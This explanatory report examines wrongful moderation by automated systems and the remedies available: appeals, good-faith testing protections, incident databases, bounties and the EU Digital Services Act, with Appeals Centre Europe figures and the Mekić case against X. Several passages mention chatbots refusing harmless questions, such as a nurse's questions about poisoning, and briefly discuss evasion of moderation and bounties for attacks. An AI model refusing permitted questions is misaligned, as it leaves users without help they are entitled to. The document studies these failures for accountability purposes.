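In 2026 TikTok removed a video by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation. The video gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that TikTok classified the video as "violent and criminal behaviour", said automated systems had identified the violation, and rejected an appeal.

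TikTok removed the penalty on Full Fact's account after staff completed a quiz about the rules, but the video stayed down. On 2 April, Full Fact published a report of what had happened. By 7 April, TikTok had restored the video and told Full Fact that the removal was a moderation error.

The order of events suggests that publicity helped, as it seems to have for the Facebook and Instagram users whose bans the BBC raised with Meta. But a slower internal review could have reached the same decision that week. Either way, the appeal had failed to correct a mistake that TikTok later admitted.

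Full Fact also suspected that the software had reacted to keywords or themes without accounting for the video's purpose. That is plausible, but Full Fact didn't test it. The reversal confirms that the decision was wrong but doesn't explain why TikTok made it.

Developers can use such cases to check an appeals process with little effort. If a company reverses many rejected appeals after journalists call, its reviewers are probably missing errors that a second look would catch. No AI Lockout makes a related complaint, that ordinary users have only "a form and silence" while people with an audience can use public pressure. A company could reduce this advantage by reviewing a random sample of rejected appeals each month as carefully as it would a case in the news.

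### Protection for people who test in good faith

A user who tests a safeguard by sending prompts that look prohibited may lose her account. According to Stanford HAI, leading AI companies' terms of service have prohibited outside safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people who test AI systems responsibly.

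In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard set of legal protections for AI researchers that companies can choose to adopt. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt them agree not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. CyberScoop also found that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside testing, with OpenAI choosing its own network of testers.

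Legal protection matters most to professional testers, whom a company might sue. A nurse who wants to know why a chatbot refuses her questions about poisoning is more worried about losing her account, and a promise not to sue doesn't stop software from closing it. She would benefit more from a test mode without penalties, limited to subjects where it wouldn't help attackers.

### Could publishing a trigger help people evade the system?

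The main objection to publishing users' findings is that this also informs the people the system is meant to stop. Companies take evasion seriously enough to pay for private reports of it, as OpenAI does for ways around its bans. Anthropic hid one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards at launch because of a similar worry.

This objection still holds despite Twitter's openness. The company could publish its cropping code because hardly anyone stood to gain by fooling it, and the code was already open source before the bounty. Spammers and harassers, however, have a lot to gain by fooling a moderation system.

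How much a published finding helps someone evade moderation depends partly on what it reveals. An offender learns very little about how to get prohibited material through from a report that harmless chessboards lead to bans. A report that a filter misses most abuse that doesn't contain particular words is more useful to a harasser. Reports of wrongful flags usually give offenders little help, although a false positive can reveal what a classifier relies on.

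The effect of publishing findings also depends on how difficult and risky testing is. When a test is free and takes a few seconds, determined offenders can run their own and keep the results to themselves, so keeping findings quiet mostly hurts innocent users, who need to share results. On a service that bans people after one upload, the risk of a ban helps protect the system, and a detailed public guide would spare offenders that risk. The companies' documents contain no measurements of how much publication has increased evasion, so the size of the risk is unknown.

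Private reporting with a deadline would reduce the risk. Deng and colleagues suggest doing what security researchers do, which is to tell the company first and publish if the company doesn't fix the problem within an agreed time. Anthropic already comes close to this in its policy for security flaws, in which it supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing.

The arrangement needs some changes for wrongful flags. A software company can often close a security hole completely, but a classifier that flags fewer innocent people may also miss more offenders, so users and the company could disagree about whether the problem is fixed. Waiting to publish also harms people the system is still wrongly flagging. Discord's bug caused about 130 wrongful bans a day, so 30 days of silence could have led to about 3,900 more.

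Users could avoid most of this harm by publishing the symptom immediately and holding back the details. A post saying "Discord is banning people over harmless pictures, including grids" would warn other users and help those already banned find one another. Users could send the exact files, and any variations that passed, only to the company. If the company did nothing by the deadline, they could give the full evidence to an independent researcher before deciding how much to make public.

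### What incident databases add

A report to one company doesn't reach others with the same fault. Bluesky, for example, sends images to a commercial classifier that other services can also buy, so a mistake Bluesky's users find could affect people elsewhere. A shared record of these mistakes would let other services check their own systems.

Such records include the open database that receives IndieLabel's reports and public incident databases, which collect cases that have already caused harm. The AI Incident Database entry on the Discord bans links a news report to the company's explanation, so readers can compare them. The database also accepts *variants*, which are similar cases with the same cause and system. Variants don't need press coverage, so a banned user could add one.

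These databases can also spread mistakes. According to the OECD monitor's AI-generated summary, harmless images led to bans by "bypassing human review". Discord said that reviewers had cleared the images but a bug had kept the bans in place. A developer who relied on the summary might add more reviewers, when the useful precaution would be to check that an account reopens after a reviewer clears it.

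The number of entries also does not measure how common a fault is. The database records more than 8,000 Discord bans as one incident, and it could give a single person's ban its own entry. The database is better suited to checking whether a type of failure has happened before. Someone designing a new penalty system could read the Discord entry and test for the same bug before launch.

### Who pays for the testing

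Chowdhury told Tech Brew that when people investigate companies' systems without reward, the companies are "essentially getting free labor". The users who tested Twitter's cropping in 2020 gave the company a research question, many examples and a strong incentive to investigate, but the bounty paid only for later discoveries. Tech Brew's account implies that about 32 entries had arrived by the deadline, and there were five prizes, so most entrants were also unpaid.

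All 12 practitioners in the study by Deng and colleagues said they paid the users they recruited. Payment is straightforward when a company assigns a task, but five practitioners struggled to see how it would work when users lead the audit. A company could pay for time, useful hypotheses or confirmed faults, and each would encourage different behaviour. One team dropped its plan to reward good feedback because it couldn't define "good".

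The work is also emotionally difficult. People who have experienced a form of prejudice are often best at recognising it, so during an audit they may have to read more of the abuse that already affects them most. Deng and colleagues also warn that a company could put users' work to purposes they would not have chosen. For example, a group might report slurs to protect its members, and the company might then use those examples to justify removing more of the group's own posts.

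Many people who test a moderation system mainly want their post or account back, and some would object to being treated as contractors. They may value a prompt correction and an explanation more than a small fee. Paying for every wrongful flag would also be expensive and invite fraud. Paying $100 for each of Anthropic's 42,000 successful appeals would have cost $4.2 million in six months.

A bounty for patterns would be more practical. OpenAI already requires that certain attacks on its agents work at least half the time before it pays for a report. It could reward groups for similar evidence that a harmless type of request triggers a flag while a control request passes. A 50% requirement would exclude many intermittent refusals, so the company might accept a lower rate if the testers had made enough attempts to measure it.

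## European appeals as a check on moderation errors

Companies can withdraw voluntary feedback buttons and appeal forms, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online services that carry other people's content, makes some of these routes compulsory. It entitles users to an explanation, an appeal to the platform and a review by an outside body.

### From an explanation to an outside review

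Article 17 requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to give a *statement of reasons* when they restrict a user because they consider her content illegal or contrary to their terms. The restriction may be removal, demotion, loss of payments or account closure, so the article covers YouTube's demonetisation and shadow bans on X as well as outright bans.

The Court of Amsterdam (2024) quotes the article's requirements in a judgment against X. The company must state what it has restricted and for how long, the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that the company must do this without being asked.

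A proper statement of reasons under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act would tell a banned Instagram user which rule she was accused of breaking and what the accusation was based on, so she wouldn't have to search years of posts for the reason. She still wouldn't learn the classifier's score or threshold. Article 17 also doesn't require an explanation when a platform shows a video to few people only because its algorithm predicts little interest in it.

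Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals* adds up the figures in the largest services' official reports for the second half of 2025. The services that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed the original decision, at least in part, in 17.7 million of them (39%). Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

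Article 21 lets users go to an independent dispute body. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine certified bodies in eight EU countries. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user usually pays nothing. People can also go to a dispute body when a platform has refused to remove something they reported. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

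Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use it to count decisions by platform, type of restriction and use of automation. It doesn't contain the posts, so nobody can use it to check whether the decisions were right.

### What Appeals Centre Europe found

One of the dispute bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and it had decided about 10,300 by the end of the period, taking 65 days on average.

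In 2,907 of these decisions, its staff could look at the content and judge whether the platform had followed its own policies. They disagreed with the platform in 1,714 cases, or 59%, an average that combines two opposite kinds of mistake.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removed content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
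| The platform left content up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Nearly three-quarters of the reviewed cases were about content a platform had left up, so the 59% mainly reflects failures to remove it. The 52% is more relevant to people whose posts a platform has wrongly flagged.

The centre overturned 65 of 100 removals for restricted goods and services, 48% of those for nudity and 45% of those for hate speech. The overturn rate was 55% for Facebook, 49% for TikTok and 47% for Instagram, but these differences could be due to chance. A Czech photographer successfully challenged the removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the picture about three months after he complained.

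The centre overturned 70% of platforms' decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. The rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 disputes over content left up that the centre could review, nearly half of all such disputes. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of them about posts in Slovak. The Polish group won 64%.

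These groups use disputes partly to audit the platforms. They collect the decisions into datasets and look for kinds of hate speech that moderation keeps missing. Their results are good evidence that platforms miss a lot of hate speech in Slovak, but not that TikTok handles it worse than YouTube, because the groups may have sent in different kinds of posts from each site.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

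The centre decided the other 7,378 disputes, 72% of the total, by default. If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days of the centre's request, the centre may decide for the user without seeing it. Counting these decisions as reversals would raise the platforms' loss rate from 59% to 88%, but a default decision shows only that the platform did not send the content.

Most default decisions concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram. According to the centre, platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, or send the user's profile description instead. The banned user then gets a non-binding decision in her favour, without a finding on whether the ban was a mistake.

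The centre doesn't take some of the most serious cases, such as those about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, which rules out many of the Facebook and Instagram users who had complained to the BBC. It also doesn't cover Discord. Since March 2026 it has accepted disputes about demotion, but the report has no results for these yet.

Another body, User Rights in Berlin, had similar trouble and had to decide 66% of the relevant disputes over restricted content on the basis of missing information, according to Eder and colleagues, some of whom work there. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings, compared with 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review.

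Compliance varies widely by platform. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and no change was needed. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

RTÉ gives a more favourable figure for Meta, based on the Appeals Centre's earlier data. By the end of August 2025, Meta had implemented around half of the centre's overturn decisions to which it had responded, or about 100 cases. That measure favours companies that mostly reply when they intend to comply. The centre still doesn't get consistent information about compliance. After more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' cases, it knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented.

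### Why half of appeals can succeed when 2% of removals are wrong

As with Anthropic's bans, the decisions that people appeal are probably wrong more often than the rest, so the 52% doesn't show that platforms get half their removals wrong. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 (2%) | 100,000 (10%) |
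| Appeals against wrongful removals | 2,000 (10% of them) | 10,000 (10% of them) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 1,960 (0.2% of them) | 45,000 (5% of them) |
| Overturn rate | 51% | 18% |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes as platform A, yet its overturn rate is about a third of platform A's. The rate is lower because people whose posts broke the rules appeal much more often on platform B, perhaps because the form takes one click.

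The general relation is simplest in odds, the number of wrong decisions for each right one:

odds of a reversal = odds of an error × *k*

Here *k* is how many times more likely a wrongly moderated user is to appeal than a correctly moderated one. The Appeals Centre's 52% would mean an error rate of about 2% if *k* were 50, and about 18% if *k* were 5. Nobody has published a value of *k* for these disputes. Few users know that the bodies exist, and those who find them are probably unusually determined, so *k* could be large.

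Platforms also affect which cases reach a reviewer. A platform may concede before review when it sees an obvious mistake, as happened in 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, which leaves harder cases for review. It may also be more willing to send the reviewer the content when it expects to win. Either would make the overturn rate after review lower than if all disputes were reviewed.

Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use trends in the decisions to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems. The individual decisions are useful because each comes with an outsider's judgement and often a reason. But if platform A loosened its filter because half of its appeals succeed, it would be adjusting a system that is correct in 98% of removals. The 65 reversals over restricted goods are better used as a reason to recheck a random sample of such removals.

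### Danny Mekić against X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with a paid account on X, shared a news report about criticism of the EU's plan to scan private messages for child abuse images. He heard nothing from X, but on 13 October other users told him they could no longer find his account.

Mekić's account stopped appearing in suggestions when people typed his name, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow him stopped seeing them in their timelines. He wrote to X and received a standard reply that promised a review. X had an automated system that looked for posts associated with child sexual exploitation. In January 2024 X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered a temporary restriction on his whole account and that X had lifted it after finding no violation.

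Mekić sued without a lawyer, using a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000. X argued that he could still use the main functions of the service, and that its terms allowed it to withdraw features at any time. On 5 July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam held that this term was unfair to consumers and that X had broken its contract with him. It awarded him $1.87, about six days of his subscription, plus €162.43 in costs. It also ordered X to give him a proper point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay.

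The judge concluded that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA by not giving Mekić a proper statement of reasons, and rejected the argument that X was too large to explain every restriction. But he refused to issue a formal declaration or order a new statement, because Mekić had by then learned the reasons through the lawsuit. Some accounts overstate this victory. Golunova (2024), for example, writes in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* that the court declared X in violation of the article. X said at the hearing that the small-claims procedure allowed no appeal.

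In a parallel case, Mekić used EU data protection law to demand the information X held about him. X handed over notes from its internal moderation system but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and considered each of X's objections. In April 2026 the court rejected most of them, including those about labels from the content moderation system and the spam filter. X could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which might help bot operators work out how quickly its systems respond.

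This second ruling may matter more for users' tests, because a platform's labels may show why it has hidden an account. If twenty people with hidden accounts each requested their data, they could compare the labels instead of guessing at a shared trigger. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the ruling took effect immediately and showed that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. She also called it an application of existing law to one set of facts, so other platforms may still contest similar requests.

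Few users would go to this much trouble. The data case took about two and a half years from the restriction to the appeal ruling. Mekić is a legal expert, and a simple search could reveal his restriction. Leerssen notes that a user whose posts merely appear lower in other people's feeds may struggle to convince a court. Money could be a stronger incentive in other cases. A Belgian member of the European Parliament won €27,279 from Meta over undisclosed limits on his visibility, under data protection law rather than the DSA.

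### Researchers' data and official audits

Demotion in feeds is easier to detect with data from many accounts. Article 40 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to share data with researchers. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service.

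Platforms don't always cooperate with researchers' requests for data. In February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give researchers data on the reach and engagement of posts about Hungary's April election, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026). Such public data would help with a comparison like the one between political videos and recipes on TikTok, but researchers would need internal data to see which posts the platform had deliberately demoted. Creators who suspect demotion would normally have to find a researcher willing to investigate it.

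The DSA also requires the largest services to pass an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. It focused on the rules for advertising to minors, advertising based on sensitive data, and the transparency of recommendations. The auditors' methods were inconsistent across platforms, and their analysis of AI systems lacked technical depth.

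Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods developed for auditing financial accounts. Auditors inspect documents, interview managers, watch procedures and repeat some of them to confirm that a control works. These methods suit an approval process that stays the same until someone changes it. A recommendation algorithm responds to each user, so its documentation may not match what it does. In one study they cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have missed this.

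They recommend simulating users and recording how the algorithm responds, much as the researchers with bots on Twitch did, and mention audits by everyday users as a possible complement. Their study did not cover the rules on appeals, but an auditor who relies on documents could confirm that a platform has an appeals process without noticing that it rejects good appeals. Appealing the wrongful removal of a few hundred harmless posts would be a more demanding test.

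### Which of these rights apply to chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service in the law's strictest tier, which begins at 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged 185.6 million such users in the six months to 30 September. The additional duties begin in January 2027.

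OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) include risk assessments, independent audits and access for researchers, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). These duties arise from ChatGPT's search function, and it is still unclear how far they extend to conversations that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does, researchers might be able to request data on how often ChatGPT's safeguards block harmless questions.

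The designation does not settle whether a banned ChatGPT user has the rights described above. Article 17 applies to hosting services, and Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which are a type of hosting service. The law is unclear on whether search engines are also hosting services, and scholars had not reached a consensus when Lorente and Gardhouse wrote *Between search and platform* (2026). They argue that search engines are hosting services because they store what users type to improve and personalise results. They consider ChatGPT a hybrid because it also stores conversations and lets people publish custom versions of the chatbot, called GPTs.

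OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT, says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may notify" users of its reasons when it acts against them, but notice is compulsory where Article 17 applies. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't cover any chatbot.

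Even if all three articles apply to ChatGPT, they fit some safeguards better than others. Closing an account is on the list of restrictions that require a statement of reasons. Refusing a single question isn't obviously on the list, although a lawyer could argue that a refusal partly suspends the service. Switching the user to another model is even harder to fit, because she still gets an answer. The DSA therefore offers the least help with refusals and model switches, which are the complaints that chatbot users can test most easily.

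The EU's AI Act, a separate law, adds a right to complain but no right to have a decision reversed. Under *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (European Union, 2024), anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants don't appear to need to have been harmed themselves, so a user could submit a pattern found by a whole forum. The authority must take complaints into account in its work. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, it can also demand documentation, datasets and source code, which it could use to check whether a system works the way users inferred.

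The Commission's AI Office has an online complaint form, but according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, the form accepts only matters that the office alone enforces. The larger obstacle is that a complaint must concern a breach of the AI Act, and wrongly flagging a harmless post or question is not in itself a breach.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower rules to protect people who report infringements of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes an anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a company that makes or uses AI, which excludes users who have only tested a system from outside. A protected report from an employee could confirm or refute what those users suspect. The Meta employees who criticised the company's AI moderation in November could use the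 channel if they believed that what they had seen broke the Act.
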